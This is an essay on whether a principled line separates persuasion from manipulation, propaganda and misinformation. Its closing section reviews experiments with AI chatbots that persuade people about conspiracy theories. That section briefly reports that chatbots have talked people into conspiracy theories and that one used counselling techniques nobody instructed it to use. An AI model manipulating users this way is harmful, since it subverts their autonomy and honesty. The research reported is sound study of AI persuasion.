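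This is a serious problem for a principled line, because the features have no fixed weights. People can give pressure more or less weight depending on whether they want to condemn beggars or excuse them. A defender of the line can require people to choose their weights in advance and apply them to every speaker. That would rule out the worst abuses, but it wouldn't settle which weights to choose.

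This problem doesn't arise with the five surgeons. The second differs from the first only in leaving out the number of deaths, and each later surgeon does everything the previous one does and something more. As long as each of these changes counts towards manipulation or doesn't count at all, changing the weights can't reverse the order of the surgeons. So even if we can't say whether the surgeon who urges a quick decision is manipulating her patient, we know she would be more manipulative if she invented a deadline. We can often tell how to make a conversation less manipulative without knowing whether it is manipulative, or whether it is more manipulative than a quite different conversation.

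### Managing without a definition

Noggle distinguishes two groups of philosophers who do without a definition of manipulation. Ackerman and Cohen refuse on principle to define it, because they think no definition can capture the concept. Anne Barnhill, Sophie Gibert and Sunstein are more pragmatic. They may doubt that a precise definition is possible, but they mainly argue that we can do useful work without one. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is enough for the law. Neither position implies that manipulation is the same as persuasion. Similarly, people who can't define "game" can still tell games such as chess from other activities.

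Barnhill argues that, for many purposes in applied ethics, we should find the particular feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative and ask whether such influence is objectionable. In the case of the surgeon who invents a deadline, that feature is the lie, and a patient can't give proper consent if her surgeon lies about how long she has to decide. The warm voice is probably harmless. Urgency may even help if the patient's condition is getting worse. We can reach these conclusions without deciding which surgeons are manipulators.

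This approach also helps with the worry that manipulative influences can't all be wrong for the same reason if they have no element in common. There can be one reason to object to lies and another to object to threats, just as salt and sugar are bad for people in different ways. Jongepier and Klenk suggest looking at the moral status of each kind of influence separately, since we may think that sulking to get your way is always wrong but that comforting a friend is fine, even if both are manipulative. (Cohen himself thinks that manipulation is often harmless.)

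Researchers who want to measure manipulation can't easily avoid defining it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) stipulates that manipulation is persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves part of the dispute unsettled, because whether Irving's open threat to sulk counts as manipulation depends on what it means to subvert someone's autonomy.

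Barnhill's approach works less well when features matter only in combination. Suppose a surgeon doesn't mention that recovery is slow, but would say so if the patient asked. This may be acceptable, because nobody can mention everything. Being warm is also acceptable. But suppose she is warm because she has noticed that patients who like her don't ask about recovery. If we judge the omission and the warmth separately, we may find nothing wrong with either and miss that she is using warmth to keep patients from asking about what she left out.

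## Whether calling an influence manipulative already condemns it

Someone who says that a surgeon is manipulating her patients may be explaining what is wrong with her conduct, or may only be repeating that it is wrong. Skeptics who regard manipulation as a moralized concept think it can only be a repetition:

1. People call an influence manipulative only when they have already judged it wrong.
2. So the word "manipulative" reports that judgment and can't be a reason for it.
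3. A principled line between persuasion and manipulation has to explain why the two differ morally.
4. So there is no principled line.

In the same way, a prosecutor can't show that a killing was wrong by calling it murder, because she would have to show that it was wrong before she could call it murder.

### Which judgment comes first

People sometimes use the word "manipulative" in ways that support the skeptic. Suppose Tonya has been drinking and is about to drive home, and Irving asks how she would feel if she killed a child. Most people wouldn't call this manipulation. They probably would if Tonya were going on holiday without him and he asked how she would feel if he died while she was away. Both questions use an imagined death to make her feel guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making Tonya feel guilty may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral,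 so people seem to make a moral judgment before they call an influence manipulative.

But that judgment is about Tonya's plan, not Irving's question. Guilt is a more appropriate response to planning to drive drunk than to going on holiday, where it is out of place. A defender can therefore use Noggle's account of manipulation as inducing mistakes to explain the difference without first deciding whether Irving did anything wrong. The defender does lose some neutrality, because people who disagree about eating meat will also disagree about whether making a friend feel guilty about a steak is manipulative.

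People sometimes infer that a choice was manipulated because they dislike the choice. In 2015, Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller had called certain sales practices manipulative because they considered the customers' choices irrational. She thought this showed contempt for poorer people's decisions. If she is right, Akerlof and Shiller had poor evidence of manipulation, but it doesn't follow that nobody could have better evidence.

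The skeptic's first premise also has counterexamples. In one of Sophie Gibert's, a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. We can say that the negotiator manipulated him and was right to, whereas "she murdered him and was right to" sounds like a contradiction. The skeptic could reply that "manipulate" is neutral here, as it is when we say that a pilot manipulates the controls. But here we mean something more specific, that the negotiator exploited a weakness in how the man thinks about himself. If "manipulate" can describe what she did without condemning her, it does more than express a verdict.

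### Wood's case for a neutral definition

In a 2014 essay, Allen Wood argues that we should use words such as "manipulation" and "coercion" in a non-moralized sense. He thinks moral argument should identify objective facts that give us good reasons to condemn or approve of something, not just invoke our sentiments or unargued intuitions. These words are more useful, in his view, if they refer to such facts. For example, people who disagree about the surgeon can try to find out whether she said "90 percent survive" to stop her patient thinking about death, and then argue about whether that is a reason to condemn her.

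If nobody could find any such facts, a critic of the surgeon would be arguing in a circle. He would say that her wording was wrong because it was manipulative, and that it was manipulative because it was a wrong way to influence a patient. A colleague who saw nothing wrong with the wording would learn only that the critic disapproved of it.

However, using a moralized word is circular only if we offer the word itself as the explanation of why something is wrong. Lawyers can say much about which killings are wrongful without using the word "murder", by asking, for instance, whether the killer meant to kill and whether he was defending himself. "Murder" then summarizes what they have established. "Manipulation" could be a summary too, if we could say which influences are wrong without relying on that word.

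According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers share Wood's preference for avoiding fully moralized definitions. But a definition that isn't fully moralized can still mention a feature, such as deception, that we have independent reason to dislike. This would explain why "manipulative" sounds like a criticism while leaving open whether manipulation is wrong, and some philosophers think it often isn't.

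### Courtship and shy guests

Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that our duty not to manipulate people has little to do with the value of autonomy. One of her reasons is that manipulation usually leaves the target to make her own choice, and even depends on that choice. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and perhaps must cultivate, by manipulative means. Someone on a first date might hide his nerves and pick a restaurant with flattering light, and the other person might be glad he did.

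The point about choice isn't very convincing. Othello makes his own choice, but false beliefs lead him to destroy what he most values. We can reasonably count this as a loss of autonomy, even though he can still deliberate.

The example of love is harder to dismiss. A defender of the link with autonomy can say that manipulation isn't wrongful when people welcome it. People who go on dates expect candlelight, but they don't expect their date to hide a marriage. This seems right, but it distinguishes the two cases by what people have agreed to and are entitled to know, not by whether the influence is manipulative.

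Shlomo Cohen holds that manipulation is a cluster concept, but he goes further and claims that it isn't even typically bad. He thinks it only seems bad because people think of extreme examples. He counts as manipulation the use of non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities so that a conversation goes more easily, as a host might do by asking a shy guest about the one subject he knows well. The publisher's description of Cohen (2025) calls manipulation a "lubricant" of social frictions, though it also says that manipulation is often morally bad.

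Sunstein takes the opposite view in *Evaluating Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation, like lying, insults people's dignity, fails to respect their autonomy and displaces the choices of those whose lives are directly at stake. But he and Cohen may differ mainly about how much the word "manipulation" covers. Many people would call the host tactful rather than manipulative, and Sunstein could do the same. He and Cohen could then agree that the host did nothing wrong and that Iago did.

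This is a problem for anyone who wants a definition to explain why manipulation is wrong. A broad definition such as Cohen's includes so many innocent influences that it can't explain why the others are wrong. We could narrow it by excluding the innocent ones, but if we do that by judging which influences are innocent, we are again making the moral judgment before the classification. To avoid this, we need a feature that Iago's conduct has and the host's lacks, and that we could recognize without having judged either.

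### Arguments that wrong people

The moral contrast between persuasion and manipulation would also weaken if giving people good reasons could wrong them. In "Rational Persuasion as Paternalism" (2014), George Tsai argues that it can, when speakers offer reasons for the listener's own good because they don't trust her to notice or weigh those reasons herself. This can express disrespect and intrude on her by depriving her of the chance to think the matter through alone.

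Suppose a young doctor tells her mother that she may leave medicine and wants a week to think about it. Her mother doubts that she will remember to consider her pension, and that night sends ten pages of sound arguments for staying. The mother hides nothing, and every argument is worth answering, but her daughter can fairly complain that she didn't get the week she asked for. Tsai's point doesn't apply to all rational persuasion, since sending the same ten pages might have been kind if the daughter had asked for advice.

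Farbod Akhlaghi defends a broader restriction. According to *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, which examines his arguments critically, he thinks we have a duty not to interfere when others choose to undergo a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Having a child is a standard example of such an experience. He counts rational persuasion as interference, along with manipulation and force. Such a duty would sometimes have to give way, for example if a friend were about to join a violent cult to discover who she would become.

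Sally Miller Gearhart, a feminist scholar of rhetoric, objected to all persuasion. In "The Womanization of Rhetoric" (1979), she wrote that "any intent to persuade is an act of violence". She thought that teachers of rhetoric had trained speakers to conquer or convert their listeners, and that using words instead of weapons didn't excuse this. She wanted speakers to create conditions in which people could change themselves. She compared this to an egg, which nobody can turn into a chicken but which may hatch if the conditions are right.

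If Gearhart is right that intending to persuade is violence, the surgeon who gives both figures in the hope of persuading her patient is on the same side of the moral line as the one who invents a deadline. But a hiker who warns another that the bridge ahead has collapsed also intends to persuade him. If that is violence, we sometimes owe each other violence of this kind. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, whose opposite is failing to offer helpful advice or to try to stop a friend from driving home drunk, and Gearhart's principle seems to require this opposite vice.

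Sonja Foss and Cindy Griffin developed a milder version of Gearhart's idea in "Beyond Persuasion" (1995). In what they call invitational rhetoric, a speaker explains how she sees things without trying to get others to agree, and makes it safe for them to explain their own views. She aims for understanding, and listeners may change their minds, but she doesn't need them to. Foss and Griffin present this as an alternative to persuasion only in some situations.

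A surgeon could follow the advice of invitational rhetoric by telling a patient that she would have the operation herself and asking what worries the patient about it. She could also say this because she has noticed that patients who feel no pressure are more likely to agree. She is then using the invitation to persuade while hiding that she is. Invitational rhetoric is therefore open to the same abuse as argument, and the patient can't tell from the surgeon's words whether the surgeon is trying to persuade her.

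Tsai's cases show that an influence can be rational persuasion by any reasonable definition and still give the listener a legitimate complaint, though none of these writers shows that giving people arguments usually wrongs them.

### Gibert on rights

Gibert's "The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation" offers an explanation of why the moral verdicts are so mixed. In its introduction, which appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4*, she rejects what she calls the Reasoning View, on which wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs, bypasses or non-rationally influences the target's practical reasoning. Her own Reductive View is that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference.

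Several of Gibert's examples appear in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer's (2024) reply to her paper. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that he will pay more for a tie after seeing what a suit costs. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to provoke him into risky plays. Gibert thinks these influences make people reason worse without wronging them at all. By contrast, she thinks it is wrong to bring up sensitive information about a man during a negotiation so that he will be too ashamed to bargain well. Parmer suggests that the right infringed is his right to privacy.

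Another case applies the Reductive View to a manipulator who says only true things. Molly and Sue are friends, and both are interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells Tom that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him and go out with Molly. Gibert agrees that Molly wrongs Tom. On Gibert's account, she infringes his right not to be misled, and once we have said that, we don't need to add that she manipulated him.

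Molly acts wrongly on both views, so her case doesn't show which is correct. The saleswoman's case is a better test, because she makes the customer's reasoning worse without lying, invading his privacy or (on most views) violating any other right. If he has nothing to complain about, the Reasoning View counts too many influences as wrong.

Parmer thinks it is ad hoc for Gibert to claim that Tom has a right not to be misled but no right not to be manipulated, unless she can provide a general theory of such rights. He also points out that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert has to explain why they are all mistaken about what wronged them. She could answer that "You manipulated me" is like "You mistreated me", which can be a good complaint even if the wrong always consists of something more specific.

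His main reply is that manipulation may be wrong by default, so it needs special justification even when it is permissible. Knocking someone out is wrong by default, and boxing doesn't disprove this, because boxers accept rules that permit it. Basketball players may likewise give up their right not to be manipulated during a game. Gibert objects that if negotiators had given up the right not to have their reasoning made worse, shaming them would be permissible too. But people can give up one right and keep others. If you let someone into your house, he isn't trespassing, but you can still complain if he breaks down a door.

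This reply works well for games, and Gibert may need something like it herself. A feint in basketball misleads an opponent, so if people have a right not to be misled, she has to explain why players can't complain about feints. The obvious explanation is that they give up that right during the game. The reply works less well for the shop, since a customer who wants a tie may not know he has entered a contest. Parmer could say that the saleswoman wrongs the customer slightly, and he does think the ethics of these tactics are more controversial than Gibert allows.

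Massimo Renzo also defends the view that Gibert rejects. According to Free & Equal (2025), the journal that published his "Manipulation and Practical Agency", he argues, against accounts like hers, that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning. His wider theory, that manipulators turn people's agency against their own reasons, suggests what the Reductive View might miss about Molly. She leaves Tom with a false belief, as a careless remark might have done, but she also relies on his effort to work out sensibly whether he has a chance with Sue, and makes that effort serve her plan. Tom might resent being used this way more than he resents the false belief.

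A case in which manipulation plainly wrongs someone and no other right is at stake would settle the matter. The case of Daphne, who gave Gabby a series of good reasons to steer her towards option D, comes close. Daphne told no lies, and Gabby was content with D all along. The case threatens Gibert's view only if Gabby can fairly complain when she discovers the plan. Gibert would then have to find a right that Daphne infringed, perhaps a right to know about the plan. It couldn't be a right to know about every plan that involves her, because people who organize surprise parties conceal their plans too.

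Irving's sincere threat to sulk is also awkward for Gibert because her formula excludes influence that works by providing additional reasons, and the threat gives Tonya an additional reason to change her plans. It is also hard to say which of Tonya's rights he infringes, since she has no right to his good mood. Gibert may have to say that he is behaving badly without wronging Tonya.

### A line in the wrong place

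If Gibert is right, a defender could draw a clear line between influences that worsen people's reasoning and influences that don't, and apply it to every speaker, without separating right from wrong. The saleswoman would count as manipulative even though she wronged no one, while the mother with her ten pages would not, even though she wronged her daughter. The distinction would be real, like the one between spoken and written advice, but we couldn't use it to decide whom to blame.

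If manipulation is wrong by default, as Parmer believes, the line between persuasion and manipulation still matters morally. A manipulator would always need a justification, whereas someone who gives reasons would need one only in special circumstances, such as when the listener has asked to be left alone. Tsai's cases are compatible with this view, and Buss's example of courtship is too, provided that lovers have accepted some manipulation as part of courtship.

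Either way, the line between persuasion and manipulation can't settle every moral question about influence. For example, a patient is entitled to know that recovery is slow before she agrees to an operation. A surgeon who wants to keep her from asking about it can do so by being warm, or by filling the appointment with an accurate lecture on survival rates.

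## Propaganda and misinformation as labels for opponents' persuasion

People often call a message "propaganda" or "misinformation" when they oppose its cause, and "education" or "information" when they support it. Some skeptics conclude that there is no principled line between honest and dishonest political persuasion, only a line between our side and theirs. This runs together three claims:

- People apply these labels with bias.
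- No authority is neutral enough to apply them for everyone.
- The labels have no content beyond disapproval.

The labels "propaganda" and "misinformation" can have content even if people apply them unfairly. Football supporters see more fouls by the other team than by their own, and a league might be unable to find a referee who has no favourite. But a player who trips an opponent has committed a foul even if all his supporters deny it and the referee has taken a bribe. Similarly, bias and the lack of a neutral judge are reasons to distrust accusations of propaganda, and perhaps to stop governments from acting on them. Skeptics deny the line between persuasion and manipulation only if they also claim that the labels have no content.

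### Education and propaganda

Edward Bernays, an American publicist who helped found the public relations industry, gave the best-known statement of the skeptical view in 1923. In his example, importers in a tariff dispute with manufacturers publish figures showing that wages could rise while prices fall. The importers' supporters are pleased that the public is learning something important, but the manufacturers call the figures propaganda, even if anyone can verify them. Bernays thought the only real difference was the point of view: "The advocacy of what we believe in is education", and the advocacy of what we don't believe in is propaganda.

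Bernays's example is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't support his conclusion. The manufacturers are wrong to dismiss the figures if they are accurate, and the importers' supporters are wrong to call them educational if the importers made them up. Bernays also insisted that publicists give newspapers only truthful and accurate material, which would be an odd rule if everything depended on the point of view.

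Edward Bernays had partly changed his mind by the time he wrote *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928). He still called the manipulation of the public mind a kind of education, because it presents people with new questions and leaves them free to accept or reject the answers. But he now admitted that education tries to be disinterested, while propaganda takes a side. We can apply that test to people we agree with. For example, an economist who wants higher tariffs can tell that a pamphlet in favour of them is partisan.

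People are also less free to reject a message when they don't know who is behind it. In 1929 Bernays arranged for young women to smoke in New York's Easter parade as a protest for women's equality, without revealing that he worked for a tobacco company. According to the PR Museum's notes on Bernays's 1923 book, the journalist Walter Lippmann understood propaganda as intervening between the public and events to serve one's own interests, by manipulating the event or slanting information about it. The parade fits that description regardless of one's views on cigarettes or equality.

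The philosopher Jason Stanley defines propaganda more carefully in *How Propaganda Works* (2015). He thinks it can be true and sincere. For example, a politician who announces that there are Muslims among us says something true, and may believe it, but also presents Muslims as a threat. Stanley distinguishes two kinds. In supporting propaganda, a speaker appeals to an ideal and promotes it by emotional or other non-rational means. In undermining propaganda, a speaker appeals to an ideal in a way that tends to erode it, as when a government closes newspapers in the name of free debate.

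Parties of any kind can do either of these things, so the definition isn't partisan in form, but it can be hard to apply impartially. Suppose two people disagree about whether universities should consider race in admissions. One thinks equality requires it, because some applicants have faced greater obstacles, and the other thinks equality forbids it. Each can accuse the other of undermining propaganda without misusing Stanley's definition. Their accusations reflect a disagreement about what equality is and how the policy affects it, not just dislike. But we can't say which of them is right without taking a side on the policy, and a principled line is supposed to let us classify the persuasion before we do that. Stanley's definition works best where people share an understanding of the ideal, as most do in the case of the newspapers.

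### Wants that advertisers create

Economists had a similar argument about advertising. John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" in 1958, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and compared the consumer to a man assailed by demons that make him crave silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. He argued that we can't justify producing something by saying that it satisfies a want if producing it created the want. According to Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, he still thought there was an "admirable case" for satisfying even wants with frivolous or immoral origins.

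Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that we learn most of our wants from other people, and thought the innate ones were probably limited to food, shelter and sex. But he denied that learned wants are therefore unimportant. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody had written novels. Schools deliberately give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help, yet few people consider that taste worthless or blame the schools for creating it.

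This is a good objection to identifying manipulated wants by their social origin, but it leaves open whether some ways of creating wants are worse than others. A teacher who gets a pupil to read *Emma* gives her the chance to find out whether she likes it, while an advertiser who associates a cigarette with independence doesn't give a smoker a comparable chance to find out whether smoking will make her independent.

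Hayek also replied that producers influence wants without determining them, because each producer competes with the others and with the example of the consumer's neighbours. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could decide what people wanted. Their disagreement was therefore partly a factual one about how much power advertisers have. The business law scholar Michael Phillips later collected a large body of evidence on this question and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics greatly overestimate its influence.

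Competition protects consumers less than Hayek suggests when all the sellers want the same thing. Rival tobacco companies give a smoker a choice of brands, but none of them will pay to persuade her to stop. An influence can also be manipulative without being irresistible, so even a correct estimate of advertisers' power wouldn't settle which of their methods are fair.

Sarah Skwire came closer to Bernays's point when she complained that Akerlof and Shiller, in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), saw manipulation in choices they disliked. The Libertarian Institute's *TGIF* (2021) makes a similar charge against Galbraith, claiming that people who dislike markets are especially hostile to advertising.

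A critic who dislikes markets may still be right about a particular advertisement, just as Hayek, who disliked socialism, may still have been right about Galbraith. But we can test Skwire's suspicion fairly by keeping the technique and changing the product. Suppose a critic thinks a shop manipulates people by letting the smell of cinnamon rolls drift into a railway station. If she doesn't object when a wholefood bakery does the same with rye bread, she probably objects to the rolls rather than the technique.

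### The same nudge from the other party

Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, ran this test on government nudges. In their first experiment, 462 American adults read about five techniques, such as enrolling people in a programme unless they opt out, or telling them what others do. The researchers randomly paired each technique with an example, such as helping poor people claim food stamps, which liberals tend to favour, or helping rich people claim tax breaks, which conservatives tend to favour. Other examples were about teaching safe sex or intelligent design in schools.

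The participants were supposed to ignore the example and judge the technique "as a general approach to public policy". They rated how much they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. In the second experiment, everyone read about the same pension law, but some were told that the Bush administration had enforced it and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. The last two experiments tested officials. The table gives the estimated bias of very liberal and very conservative participants towards their own side, in standard deviations of the ratings.

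| Participants | What varied | Very liberal | Very conservative | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 adults | Liberal or conservative policies | 0.62 | 0.26 | < 0.001 |
| 355 adults | Obama or Bush | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 107 senior state and local officials | Food stamps or tax breaks | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
| 48 mayors | Safe sex or intelligent design | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.079 |

The first experiment provides the strongest evidence. The result for the mayors could easily be due to chance, and so could the one for the two presidents, since its P-value rises to 0.12 if we include 73 people who already knew about the law. The experiments also don't isolate the word "manipulative", because the researchers averaged all six ratings into a single score. Still, the four results are in the same direction, and they suggest that experience in government doesn't eliminate the bias.

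Some participants in the first two experiments also rated techniques with no partisan example or sponsor. Their politics made no reliable difference to these ratings (correlations of 0.00 and −0.06). Libertarians rated these techniques lower than others did, as one would expect from people who object to government interference in general. But when there was an example, ratings depended about three times as strongly on whether participants liked its goal as on how libertarian they were.

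The bias is real, but it seems to come from the cues rather than the techniques. This is a problem for the skeptical view that "manipulative" means only "used by my opponents", because participants judged the techniques, and libertarians objected to them, even when no opponents were involved. But it doesn't prove that participants were detecting manipulation. They may have agreed because they all like effective government. Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on general tests, such as whether a nudge is transparent, and illustrating each technique with policies from both parties.

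### Checking the fact-checkers

"Misinformation" sounds more objective than "propaganda" or "manipulation". It usually means false or misleading information, whatever the speaker's intentions, while "disinformation" means information that someone spreads knowing it to be false or misleading. Because misinformation can be misleading without being false, we can't always identify it by checking facts.

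The political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013) that fact-checking is harder than it looks. Fact-checkers have to choose which statements to check and how to divide them into separate claims. They also give verdicts on causes and predictions, which the available facts may not settle. For example, if a politician says "this tax will eliminate a million jobs," economists may dispute the prediction for years. Uscinski and Butler think fact-checkers treat genuine political disagreements as if one side had got the facts wrong.

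Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that they had generalized from a poor sample, which included organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. In her own study, established fact-checkers mostly agreed when they checked the same claims. But agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, and we can learn little from it about which claims the fact-checkers chose. In *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), Chloe Lim found that two leading American fact-checkers seldom checked the same statements. When they did, they agreed well on obvious truths and falsehoods but much less on statements in between.

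There are ways to test for shared bias. Conservatives have long complained that social media companies punish them more often for misinformation. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users and found that Twitter had suspended Trump supporters much more often than Biden supporters after the 2020 election. But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people, or groups of only Republicans, judged the quality. Unequal punishment is therefore weak evidence of bias unless we know how the two groups behaved. The study doesn't prove that Twitter was fair, though, since it could have had both good and bad reasons for suspending the same people.

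Other researchers disagree about how much misinformation there is. In *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023), Sacha Altay, Manon Berriche and Alberto Acerbi argue that alarm about misinformation rests on several misconceptions, including that the internet is full of misinformation and that people believe whatever they read there. They warn that counting how many people saw or shared a falsehood doesn't measure how many believed it. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reply in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024) that false beliefs about elections and vaccines have done serious damage. They also argue that many facts are beyond reasonable dispute, including that the Holocaust happened and that widespread fraud did not decide the 2020 American election.

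Both sides in this exchange treat "misinformation" as a meaningful term. Altay and colleagues claim that people exaggerate the problem, which implies that there is a problem. But its size depends on the definition. Misinformation makes up a small part of what most people read if we count only stories from sites that regularly invent news. It makes up much more if we also count true stories that give a false impression, but someone then has to decide which impressions are false.

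### A true headline about a death

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how much this choice matters in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They first tested how 130 headlines about vaccines affected people's willingness to be vaccinated against Covid-19, with a total of 18,725 participants. They then used public ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, and combined these predictions with data on how many Americans had seen each link.

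Per view, a link that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation discouraged vaccination more than an unflagged link did. But flagged links had only 8.7 million views, about 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views of links about vaccines. Allen and colleagues estimated that flagged links reduced Facebook users' intentions to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points on average, while unflagged links that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The most viewed of these unflagged links was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. It had almost 55 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

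The estimates measure intentions to get vaccinated, not actual vaccinations, and they depend on the assumption that people scrolling through Facebook respond much as they would in a survey. But the gap is so large that moderate errors wouldn't close it.

The *Tribune* headline was true, since the doctor had died and health officials were investigating. But before the pandemic, about 330 of every million Americans died in any two-week period, so if a million randomly chosen Americans had a harmless injection, we would expect about 330 to die within two weeks. Healthy people die less often, but a newspaper could still find many deaths soon after vaccination even if the vaccine had killed no one. A reader who concluded from the headline that vaccination was more dangerous than Covid-19 would have been badly wrong.

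This is the hard case for any neutral definition of misinformation, because a fact-checker can't settle it by checking whether the sentence is true. She could check whether what readers infer from it is true, but different readers infer different things. One may conclude that the vaccine is deadly, and another only that officials take reports of deaths seriously. She would also have to decide whether the newspaper should have left the story out. An unexplained death after a new medical treatment is news, and if newspapers reported such deaths only after scientists had established the cause, the public would learn of real dangers too late.

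A neutral rule would also have to apply to messages that favour vaccination. Officials and journalists often said that one of the first Covid-19 vaccines was 95 percent effective. This accurately reported a trial in which 8 vaccinated people and 162 people given a placebo fell ill. But some people may have taken it to mean that 5 in every 100 vaccinated people would fall ill, and others that vaccinated people could hardly infect anyone, which the trial hadn't tested. A fact-checker who corrects the inferences that discourage vaccination and ignores those that encourage it applies the label with bias, even if vaccination is a good idea.

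Sometimes we can look at what the speaker knew instead of arguing about readers. In *Liars know they are lying* (2024), Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues argue that we can use private documents to distinguish disinformation from honest disagreement. When the voting machine company Dominion sued Fox News, for example, court filings revealed that Fox hosts and executives had privately dismissed claims of election fraud that the network was broadcasting. We can see what was wrong with this without deciding who should have been President. The test is less useful for the *Tribune*, whose editors may have had no private doubts about a true story, and for the many people who shared it because they were worried.

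### The fight over "censorship"

The dispute about the word "misinformation" became part of American policy in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump signed an executive order against "federal censorship", claiming that the previous administration had used the fight against misinformation as cover for suppressing speech it disliked. In April the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton and leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pressing American companies to censor Americans. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report in February 2026 accusing the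 European Commission of a decade-long campaign to censor the internet. The Commission rejected the accusation.

The administration's supporters can point to real mistakes. In early 2021 Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made. It stopped removing them in May, when President Biden had intelligence agencies look further into whether the virus came from a laboratory, which is still disputed. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote in 2024 that Biden's officials had repeatedly pressed the company to remove posts about the pandemic. When two states and several individuals sued over such pressure, the Supreme Court ruled in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) that they lacked standing, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

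Misinformation researchers reply that studying false claims isn't the same as removing them. Lewandowsky and colleagues defend measures that leave people free to speak, such as publishing corrections or teaching people to recognize misleading techniques. They see the charge of censorship as a political attack on inconvenient findings. Their critics answer that a company can still hide a post because a university labelled it misinformation, whatever the researcher intended. Both points seem right. Someone else's misuse of her work doesn't make a researcher a censor, but a government can suppress a claim more easily if experts have already labelled it.

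One response is to stop relying on a single authority. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checkers, whom Zuckerberg called too politically biased, with a system like X's Community Notes. On X, users write notes on misleading posts, and a note appears publicly only if people who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. This makes it harder for one party to control the label. But most proposed notes never appear, and a false claim may go uncorrected because one party is committed to it.

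Opponents of the administration call its cancelled grants and travel bans censorship too. Its defenders say that a government may choose what research to fund and which foreigners to admit. People also apply the word "censorship" with bias, and the two sides have no judge they both trust to apply it. Yet hardly anyone concludes from this that censoring a newspaper is no different from declining to buy it.

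Facebook's critics think it was mistaken to label claims about the origin of the virus "misinformation", because it treated an open question as settled. Their complaint also depends on the word meaning more than disapproval. If the word only expressed disapproval, Facebook could not have been mistaken in applying it, since it did disapprove of the claims.

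## What experiments with AI persuaders show about the line

Chatbots have made persuasion easier to study because researchers can give them different instructions, have them talk to thousands of people and record every word. In the largest such experiment, chatbots changed the most minds when they offered many facts, which seems to favour the view that people respond to reasons. But chatbots have also used apparent facts to talk people into conspiracy theories. For each experiment, we need to ask whether people changed their minds because of reasons and, if so, whether that made the influence legitimate.

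### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, note that researchers often treat conspiracy beliefs as a prime example of resistance to evidence. They asked more than 2,100 people to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, and the evidence for it, to a chatbot called DebunkBot. The chatbot then tried to change their minds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), and it fell somewhat even among people whose identity was tied to the belief.

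The chatbot did more than argue, so its success may not be a victory for rational argument alone. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own close reading of the transcripts that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, such as affirming what people said and repeating it back to them. The original instructions told it to persuade people "based on their own reasoning" and to let them reflect, but nobody had told it to use these techniques. A participant who gave up her theory had therefore received both counterevidence and patient listening, and the transcripts don't show how much each contributed. Like the surgeon's warmth, affirming people needn't be manipulative, though it can be if the aim is to keep them from asking questions.

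Some participants resisted the chatbot both when it presented evidence and when it listened. One told the chatbot that it interpreted everything as "sunshine and rainbows", and another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations may have strengthened the beliefs they were meant to weaken.

A later study, *Just the Facts* (2026), included a condition in which the chatbot had to argue against conspiracy theories without counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason. It relied more on stories, metaphors and empathy. It told one participant that stories can grow more compelling as people pass them around, as in a game of telephone, and that person's belief fell from 76 to 40 on a 100-point scale. Another participant's belief fell from 85 to 10.

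We can't judge from a few cases how well this works on average, but they suggest that it is hard to remove reasons from a conversation. If stories tend to grow more dramatic as people repeat them, we have reason to be wary of a dramatic story, even one presented as a comparison with a children's game.

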